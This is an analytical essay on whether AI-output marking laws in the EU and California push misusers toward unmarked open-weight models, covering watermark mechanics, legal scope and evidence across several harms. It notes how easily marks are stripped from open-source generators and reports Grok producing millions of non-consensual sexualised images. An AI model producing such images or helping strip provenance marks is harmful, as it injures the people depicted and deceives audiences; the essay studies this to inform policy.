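# Do marking requirements on leading AI models push misuse towards unmarked open-weight models?

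## What marking rules require and which models they cover

People often cannot tell text, images, audio and video made by generative AI from human work. Since 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output by attaching or building in a signal that AI made or altered it. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that the aim is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud.

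One objection to such rules is that they will burden honest users while misuse continues by another route. On this view, large commercial services will comply, so their ordinary users will get marked output, but people who want to deceive will pick a model that adds no mark. The obvious candidates are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement.

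The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), expects ordinary people to accept labels that a provider adds automatically, while "the unscrupulous will evade them" and free-speech enthusiasts find services that add none. She compares the rules to mandatory labels on spam email, whose history she calls hopeless. In *Beyond Watermarks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that unmarked open models will be "readily available everywhere even if some jurisdictions adopt watermarking requirements". *Position* (2025), a paper on commercial incentives, raises a similar concern about people with no bad intent. If one company adopts a text watermark, customers who fear the label can move to a rival without one or run an open model at home, and the company loses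 their business.

These critics still see some value in marking. Klyman and DiResta expect it to add friction for the average user and probably to reduce the volume of manipulative content. Edwards expects that most people who are neither technical nor criminal will never bother to use tools that remove marks.

A misuser, meaning someone who uses generative AI to deceive or harm, can respond to a mark in four ways:

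- leave it in place, betting that nobody will check;
- remove it, destroying the mark while keeping the content usable;
- switch to a model that adds no mark;
- give up.

How much misuse the marking rules displace depends on how many misusers switch to unmarked models because of them. Hardly anyone needs to switch if they can remove the mark in a few seconds, or can safely leave it in place because platforms and victims rarely check. The unmarked model also has to be good enough for the job and not much harder to run. Misusers who already used unmarked models before August 2026 did not switch because of the law, so counting all misuse of open-weight models as displacement would overstate its effect.

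### Signed metadata, watermarks and visible labels

Signed metadata is a record of how a file was made, stored in the file alongside the content. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. The provider writes a statement, for example that its system generated the image on a certain day, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with C2PA software can check the signature, and any change to the statement makes the signature invalid. Deleting the record is much easier than forging one. A screenshot or a format conversion produces a copy without the record, and that copy looks like any file that never had one.

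A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself. A detector, software that checks content for a particular provider's mark, can find the pattern with the right key. In images the pattern usually consists of slight changes to pixel values, and in audio it may be sound at frequencies people cannot hear. Copying the content also copies the pattern, although heavy editing can destroy it.

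A visible label is a caption, icon or notice for people to read. In the EU, the duty to add one falls mainly on those who use AI professionally, who must disclose deepfakes under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. The European Commission's examples include posting deepfakes on social media in that capacity and putting them on a family Christmas card. The AI tool's provider must still mark the file, so for content from private individuals, the provider's hidden mark is often the only one that the AI Act requires.

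### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no pixels to adjust and no file to carry a record, so providers hide the pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which the company published when it announced a watermark for its Claude models, gives the steps:

1. A language model builds text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each point it gives every possible next word a probability. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely and "sugary" is not.
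2. Ordinarily the software draws a random number to settle which of the likely words to use.
3. With a watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the few words that came before. To anyone without the key the result still looks random.
4. A detector that holds the key repeats the calculation at every position in a finished text and tests whether the words match the key's choices more often than chance would allow.

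The key may select "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, depending on the preceding words, so the watermark does not push the model towards "grey" in general.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Both belong to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, whose scheme shows the arithmetic most simply. Suppose candidate word $i$ has probability $p_i$. The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the word with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$. Across many contexts, each word is picked with probability exactly $p_i$, so the model's overall word frequencies do not change. The detector looks up $r$ for each word in the text and adds up $-\ln(1-r)$.

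Text written without the key scores 1 per word on average. Where the model had two equally good options, the watermark picks the one with the larger $r$, which raises the average score to 1.5. Where only one word would do, the average stays at 1. In a 200-word passage where a quarter of the words offered an even two-way choice, unmarked text scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Marked text averages 225, less than two standard deviations higher. A detector set to catch half of such marked passages would wrongly flag about 4% of human-written ones. With 2,000 words and the same mix, the difference grows to 250 and the standard deviation to 45, so mistakes become very rare. These figures are only an illustration, since real text often offers more than two options and real detectors use better statistics, but greater length and freedom of word choice also make real watermarks easier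 to detect. Anthropic warns that its watermark is weak on short samples and sparse in factual passages. For example, only "Mathematica" will do after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

Anthropic's key can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but it cannot show that a human or another AI wrote it. Output from an unmarked model therefore gives the same detection result as human writing, which is what a misuser gains by switching.

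### Closed models, open-weight models and hosted services

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights, so people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A hosted service is a website, app or programming interface that runs a model for its users, and that model may be closed or open-weight.

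Whoever runs a model controls whether its output is marked. A closed provider generates the whole answer on its own servers, so customers can tamper with the output afterwards but cannot get an unmarked copy from the provider. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text watermark applies at the model level, so it covers the company's own apps, its API and the versions offered on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. However, text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks among likely words.

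Once a provider releases a model's weights, the marking step runs on the user's machine, in code the user can edit. Klyman and DiResta write that removing the watermark from the image generator Stable Diffusion "amounts to commenting out a single line in the source code". To remove a text watermark, the user can replace the keyed calculation with an ordinary random draw. Signing metadata requires a private key, which is no longer private if it is shipped to every user's computer. Researchers have also trained watermarks into the weights of text models, which leaves no separate step to delete, but Klyman and DiResta wrote in 2024 that no known technique is sure to persist once other developers adapt the model.

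When an open-weight model runs on someone else's server, the operator of the service controls it and can mark its output just as a closed provider does. The technical gap in marking exists only where misusers run the model themselves or find an operator who does not care whether output is marked.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure that their outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider that marks its output but offers no means of detection does not comply.

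The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, for payment or free. Providers outside the EU are covered too if people use the system's output in the EU, although the Commission adds that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there should not be enough by itself. The rule covers text, images, audio and video. It exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar, and the Commission reads it as also excluding source code, very short outputs and data passed only between machines.

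Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms.

The Act does not name a marking technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) describes how providers can comply in practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but in July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for showing compliance. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

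Because no single technique yet meets all four requirements, the Code calls for two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, on images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Free-form text, such as text copied from a chat window, cannot carry metadata and needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about 150 English words, needs neither. Scam text messages and propaganda comments under news stories are often shorter than this, in which case marking gives the people who produce them no reason to leave a closed model.

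Signatories must also offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Since text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may limit the text detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Anthropic has limited its text detector to eligible organisations in a private preview, so members of the public cannot yet use it to check a suspicious letter.

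About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Not all of them are providers, because the Code has a second section for companies that merely use AI and must label deepfakes, and the European Commission invited organisations to sign only the sections that apply to them.

### Open-source systems and bare weights

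The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but the exemption does not extend to Article 50. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the European Commission states that providers of open-source AI systems "still need to ensure compliance with their respective transparency obligations". Under paragraph 24, however, providers of free and open-source components, including "software, data, models, tools, services or processes" for building into an AI system, have no duties under Article 50 where these "do not constitute in themselves (in part or in whole) an AI system". The Commission encourages them to build in marking where that is proportionate and feasible. Under paragraph 27, Article 50 likewise does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, open or closed, but the Commission recommends marking at the model level. The Commission adds that, for models that pose systemic risk, marking may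 where appropriate form part of the wider safety measures that the Act requires.

The duty therefore depends on when a model becomes a system. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* cites Recital 97 of the Act, under which a model must first gain further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights on a download site is a component, but the same weights inside a free desktop program with a text box make a system, and the program's publisher must mark its output. Many releases fall in between, such as weights that come with a short script for running them, and neither paragraph gives an example that would settle such a case. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) lists the sharper line between systems and components among the notable changes from the draft guidelines.

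The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the Commission approved their content but delayed formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

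Putting the legal duty next to the technical control gives four cases:

| How the misuser runs the model | Who must mark under Article 50(2) | Can the user switch the mark off? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model, through the developer's service | The developer | No, only remove it afterwards |
| Open-weight model, through a hosted service | The operator of the service | No, if the operator complies |
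| Open-source program on the user's own computer | The publisher of the program | Yes, by editing the code |
| Bare weights with the user's own software | Nobody who supplied the weights | Usually there is no mark to switch off |

The law covers systems built on open-weight models, as the second row shows, although people sometimes state the displacement claim as if it did not. The law firm Freshfields explains that when one company supplies a model and another builds it into a system, the second company is the provider of that system. A website that sells images from a downloaded model to customers in the EU therefore has the same duty as the largest closed developer, though whether it complies depends on enforcement.

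The marking duty may not disappear entirely in the last row. The Commission treats an organisation that builds a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes as both provider and user, with the duties of both. By the same reasoning, a fraud ring that assembles its own image generator might be required to watermark its output under EU law, but it will not comply. The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) adds little for someone who runs the model at home. Signatories' terms of use must forbid tampering with metadata, but for open-source systems and models a notice in the documentation is enough. The Code also excuses signatories from keeping signing keys secure where a system runs locally and does not allow it.

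### California's duty on large providers

California's rule covers fewer types of content and treats open models differently. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. Where feasible, the disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label and offer a free public detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single breach lasting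 a full year would cost about $1.8 million. The legislature moved the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

The California act does not require marks on text, so a fraudster who needs only written English can use any model without the act requiring a mark on the output. The sections that require the disclosure and the detector mention only image, video and audio content. Some commentary, including Edwards, describes the act as covering AI-generated text, probably because its definitions list text among the things a generative system can produce.

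The act does not distinguish between systems and components as the Commission does. It defines a generative AI system as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content, which could plausibly include a popular open-weight model. But the duty depends on the number of monthly users, and the act does not explain how to count people who run a downloaded copy at home. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it. Revoking a licence does not stop a downloaded copy from running, which is one reason the legislature added a separate rule for download sites, in force from January 2027.

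## Which models misusers use today

Misusers who were already using unmarked models do not count towards displacement, so any estimate of displacement needs a baseline. That baseline is the closed-model share, the proportion of misusers' AI-made items for a given purpose that come from closed models.

Nobody measures that share directly. OpenAI can look through requests to its own models but not requests to Google's, and no company has a record of requests to a model on a home computer. Researchers who collect finished images from public sites see work from every kind of model, but they have to guess which one made each file. Even when they guess correctly, they can't tell from the picture whether the user ran an open-weight model at home or paid a website to run it. That matters because the EU's marking duty is easy to apply only to the website.

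### Sexual deepfakes of adults

"Nudify" sites take an uploaded photo of a clothed person and return a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and online harm, counted 181 of them in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. These figures don't measure how many images people made, because some visitors leave without making any. The combined total may also count someone who tries three sites three times.

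*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 such services as built on open-source models, which makes them hosted open-weight services. An operator could secretly resell a closed model, but the big closed providers forbid this use and can cut off a customer who attempts it.

The sites rely on mainstream technology companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Indicator estimated the trade's revenue at over $36 million. Its article *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. ISD's total is larger, but it covers many more sites and counts visitors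 rather than visits, so the difference between the two totals is not evidence of growth.

Other misusers download a model and run it themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 image models tagged "celebrity" on a large download site. The tag means that the maker adapted the model to depict a particular real person. These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 deepfake models from two sites that the study examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

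The study shows that many unmarked tools were in circulation well over a year before the marking duty began. It cannot show what share of misuse involves closed models, because Hawkins and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Downloads are also a poor guide to use, because one copy can produce thousands of images or none. Not all of these models are for sexual content. Makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and very few with anything more explicit, though the site's rules gave them a reason to avoid explicit tags.

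*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) has the best evidence on finished content. It covers 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, on a 4chan board where people ask for sexual fakes and more skilled users make them. The posts included 24,105 sexual fakes, of which about a third were videos and 56% depicted people who were not celebrities.

Cui and colleagues then ran a commercial detector that guesses which model made a file. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, both open-weight. Two open-weight video models accounted for 66.5% and 7.3% of the videos. Counting images and videos together, these open-weight models made about 64% of the roughly 21,700 files that the detector could attribute. Closed models therefore made at most 36%, and probably far less, because the remainder must include other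 open-weight models. Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of someone getting such content from a general-purpose service that restricts it.

That figure has some error, because the detector's guesses may be wrong and the count leaves out 2,363 edited photographs, which the detector often misclassifies as real. The board also attracts enthusiasts, a small group of whom produce most of its content, and one user made 780 items. Its mix of models therefore reflects the preferences of people who like running their own models. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to use a website.

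### The Grok episode

For a few weeks the pattern was different. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generates images on xAI's own servers. On the social network X, which xAI owned at the time, anyone could reply to a photo, ask Grok to alter it and get the result as a public post. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to alter photos of women and children in the same way without their consent.

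*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

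The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million across 11 days. The group counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. A third sample, in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), fell between the two, with 53% of some 20,000 images showing people in minimal attire. None of the three samples shows how many of the people were real and had not consented, so the totals overstate the number of non-consensual deepfakes. Even so, the scale was new, since one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

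On 8 January X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured the misuse that remained. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, of which 50,041 contained an image they could analyse. A model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of the image conversations) a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had made it. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The requests came from 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted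 for 56% of the images.

The fall from around half of all images to 3% is partly due to a difference in definition, since Fontana and colleagues did not count every picture of someone in swimwear. They also missed posts that users or X had already deleted, and everything people made in private. Their data do not show where January's other users went. Some may have moved to nudify sites, but many were probably following a craze that a famous man had started and would not have looked for another tool.

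A rough calculation shows how widely the closed-model share can vary. If one in a hundred of the 40 million monthly visitors to nudify sites makes a single image, that is 400,000 images a month. If Grok's public output returned to its December level of about 35,000 images a day and 3% of them were abusive, Grok would add about 31,000 abusive images a month, or 7% of the combined total. On the same assumption about visitors, Grok's share in early January would have been above 80%. If one visitor in four makes an image, Grok's share was at most about 23% during the January surge and well under 1% after it.

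Private use of closed services would raise the later figures by an unknown amount. So would the mix of tools described in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026), where people who make AI sexual content, consensual or not, use tools from large model companies and independent developers, as well as specialised apps. A range of 5–30% seems reasonable for the months after the limits.

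### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to have it taken down. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos found in 2025 as showing realistic abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. In October the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

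The IWF writes that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice for offenders". Its analysts have seen members of dark-web forums warn each other off cloud-based models, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. The members fear surveillance, data retention and the risk that a company could trace a request to a person. Hosted open-weight services carry the same risk, so this group leans towards running models on its own machines. In January 2026 a forum user did share 16 images that they attributed to Grok, three of them criminal under British law, but the IWF could not verify where the images came from.

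The IWF gives no percentages, and its evidence is incomplete. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it, so they probably count some convincing fakes as photographs. They cannot see material that stays on private devices or passes through encrypted networks. Offenders on dark-web forums are also the most worried about being caught. The IWF describes children using nudify apps on the open web against other children, and those apps are mostly hosted services running open-weight models.

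Grok complicates the estimate here too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000 in 11 days, nearly three times the IWF's total for 2025. But the IWF counts individual items that its analysts have assessed as realistic abuse, while the Center's figure is a projection that includes children in revealing clothing. For the kind of material the IWF counts, a closed-model share of 0–15% fits the evidence.

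### Covert propaganda

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network had set up more than 300 sites that year. It concluded that the operators were writing articles on their own servers instead of using Western AI services. They used copies of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, modified so that they lack the original's refusals. CopyCop had therefore left the closed providers by September 2025, 11 months before any marking duty applied, so what it publishes now doesn't count as misuse displaced by marking requirements.

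Closed providers have reported many operations that were still using their models. OpenAI, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as influence campaigns. In spring 2025, Anthropic described a firm that sold political influence and used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas, including to decide when each should like or comment on a post. Google, in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), found that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of the use of Gemini by influence operations.

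Google's figure covers only operators who used Gemini and were careless enough for Google to notice, so it is weak evidence of which country makes the most AI propaganda. All such reports share this bias, and no provider's list can include an operation that runs its own model. Recorded Future sees the finished articles but has to infer which model wrote them from whatever traces the operators leave behind.

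Known misuse cases on closed models clearly outnumber those on self-run models. The gap may be much smaller by volume of content, because one operation with its own servers and hundreds of sites can publish without limit. Some operators also use several companies' models at once. The estimate is therefore wide, at about 40–85%.

### Fraud and impersonation

Fraudsters use text models to write and translate messages, and voice models to imitate a relative, a boss or a public figure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a Telegram bot that had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped romance scammers write warm, fluent replies. The bot advertised Claude as its emotionally intelligent option. Scammers who used it never dealt with Anthropic, and some probably didn't know or care which model wrote their replies.

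Commercial voice cloning has been easy to abuse. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six products in early 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. The security firm Pindrop concluded that the voice had most likely come from ElevenLabs, a closed service.

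Nobody has identified the models behind a representative sample of fraudulent calls or messages. Victims rarely keep the audio, and the voice model can't be identified from a transcript. The cases that investigators do trace are skewed towards closed services, because a company can confirm from its account records that its model was used, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no such records. Closed services are probably still more convenient, which suggests that they account for 50–90% of this misuse, though both ends of that range are very uncertain.

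### Undisclosed AI text in coursework and spam

Student use is the easiest to measure, because researchers can survey students. Josh Freeman of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, reported in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* that 88% of 1,041 undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. In 2024 the Digital Education Council asked 3,839 students in 16 countries which tools they used. The most common were ChatGPT (66%), Grammarly (25%) and Microsoft Copilot (25%), all closed services.

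Both surveys cover permitted use as well as cheating, and students may understate the cheating. Neither problem is likely to change the ranking of tools much, since a student with a deadline has little reason to set up a model at home. The main open-weight exception is the free app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights but also hosts them, so students can use them without any setup. A closed-model share of 85–97% allows for use of this app.

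There is almost no evidence about which models spammers use. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam that Barracuda's filters caught in April 2025, but their method does not identify the model. Spam can be short and takes little skill to write, so either a cheap open-weight model or a free account on a closed one would be enough.

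### What draws misusers to a model

Ease of use explains much of this. Grok put the tool, the victims' photos and an audience in one place, and its image output rose fourteenfold within days. On the 4chan board, people who cannot run a model ask someone else to do it. Nudify operators advertise on Facebook and Instagram, where Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 of these tools in the autumn of 2025.

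Misusers needed Grok to comply with their requests as well as be convenient. Models that refuse fewer requests attract people whose requests other models turn down, which is also the simplest explanation for CopyCop's choice of a model without refusals. Offenders against children also want anonymity, and do a good deal of extra work to get it.

None of the evidence shows misusers choosing a model because it adds no mark. People who make sexual deepfakes often tolerate a visible label. Grok's images appeared as posts from Grok's own account, so everybody who saw them there knew AI had made them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* notes that makers of such images often label them as AI-generated, or add a caption denying that they show the real person, before posting them. The images humiliate the person depicted even if nobody believes they are real. The dark-web users who fear being traced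 might dislike a mark that includes a unique identifier, as California requires, but most of them had already rejected closed services.

All these data date from before marking became compulsory in August 2026, so they cannot settle how misusers will respond to it. Fraud, propaganda and undisclosed AI use in coursework depend on the audience taking the content for human work, so a mark is a much bigger threat to them than to other misuse. Closed models also have their highest shares in these three kinds of misuse, so misusers are most likely to switch to unmarked open-weight models here.

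The ranges below are judgements from uneven evidence, not measurements. They describe the position just before the marking duty began.

| Harm | Closed-model share | Where most of the rest comes from | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | 5–30%, and possibly above 80% during the Grok surge | Hosted open-weight services | Low to medium |
| AI child sexual abuse imagery | 0–15% | Locally run open-weight models | Medium |
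| Covert propaganda | 40–85% | Open-weight models on the operators' own servers | Low |
| Fraud and impersonation | 50–90% | Unknown | Low |
| Undisclosed AI text in coursework | 85–97% | Hosted open-weight services | Medium to high |
| Spam | 20–90% | Unknown | Very low |

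## What an unmarked open-weight model offers a misuser

A fraudster, propagandist or student who leaves a closed model to avoid its mark has to accept a weaker model and find somewhere to run it. By late 2026, neither is much of an obstacle to producing a letter, an essay or a fake photograph, but long automated operations are harder to move.

### The gap in text

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a progress index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model,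 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when its weights came out, close to the 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, so on this index open-weight developers have kept pace without catching up.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI had put another Chinese model eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

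Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and three leading closed models scored 91–96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the same three scored 61–80%. PortBench tasks are also much longer than answering a question, so the test being unpublished may not fully explain the wider gap.

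Ordinary readers would barely notice a gap of this size. Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking in the last week of November with 1527 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, was 22nd with 1488. Under the Elo formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

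### Why long operations are different

Open-weight models have been good enough for many kinds of misuse for some time. A model's average quality hardly matters when a person picks the result. Someone faking a photograph, for example, can generate twenty images, throw away the ones with odd hands and post the best.

In an automated operation, nobody picks the best attempt at each step, so errors add up. If a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 74% of its attempts, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 40%. A difference in accuracy too small to notice in a single email can therefore nearly halve the success rate of a long task.

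GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 trail the leading closed models in tests of hacking ability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 about four months behind those models on narrow tasks and about seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so these averages understate the difference.

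A marking rule gives hackers little reason to switch to unmarked models, because the European Commission reads the EU duty as excluding source code. The hacking results are relevant here as a proxy for other long tasks, such as running a hundred fake personas or keeping up dozens of romance scams for weeks. The proxy is imperfect because a persona can carry on after one clumsy comment, whereas a failed exploit can end an attack. The gap between open-weight and closed models is also changing. UK AISI measured it at 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that closed models are sold for.

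An operator could also use a closed model for plans, schedules and target lists, and an open-weight model for public posts. Marks on the internal documents wouldn't expose the operation, because nobody outside it reads them. The operator would give up very little quality, although the closed provider could still notice the account and ban it.

### Images, video and voice

Closed models also lead in image generation. In September, OpenAI's GPT Images 2.5 took the top two places in Artificial Analysis's image ranking, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts* (2026). In late November, the highest-ranked Chinese image model on Arena was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in 11th place, according to the IT之家 summary.

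A model's rank matters less for images than for text. The image company Everypixel had 13 production professionals judge leading models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen Image and of Flux, two families with open-weight members. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that the evaluators could no longer agree on a single winner because obvious failures had become rare. In direct comparison, the top model had no statistically clear advantage over real photographs. This is a single test by a company that sells image generation. But if professionals struggle to tell the top models' images from photographs, a victim glancing at a phone will not do better, and an open-weight model some way down the ranking is probably convincing enough to deceive them.

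For video, misusers' choices are better evidence than rankings. Two open-weight models made roughly three-quarters of the sexual deepfake videos that Cui and colleagues traced on 4chan early in 2026, so those users found the quality acceptable. This is weak evidence about fake news clips with several speakers and matching sound, where closed models may have a larger lead. Voice is the least certain of the four. Open-weight models that clone a voice from a few seconds of speech have existed since at least 2024, and phone lines cut off the high frequencies in which flaws are easiest to hear. It is unclear how close these models now come to the best commercial service, but a scam call probably does not need that level of quality.

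### What it costs to run one at home

Generating images with an open-weight model can be cheap. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen Image 2.1 has only 7 billion parameters. It produces a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, according to Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Nvidia launched that gaming card in 2020 at $1,499, and many gamers already own a comparable one. The card draws about 350 watts, so at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour the electricity for one image costs less than a tenth of a cent. The title's claim that the model beats Google's rests on Alibaba's own benchmarks.

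The same machine can produce text of moderate quality. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. If that still holds, a gaming PC in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the closed models of late 2025. The Telegram bot for romance scammers that Anthropic described in August 2025 used closed models no better than those.

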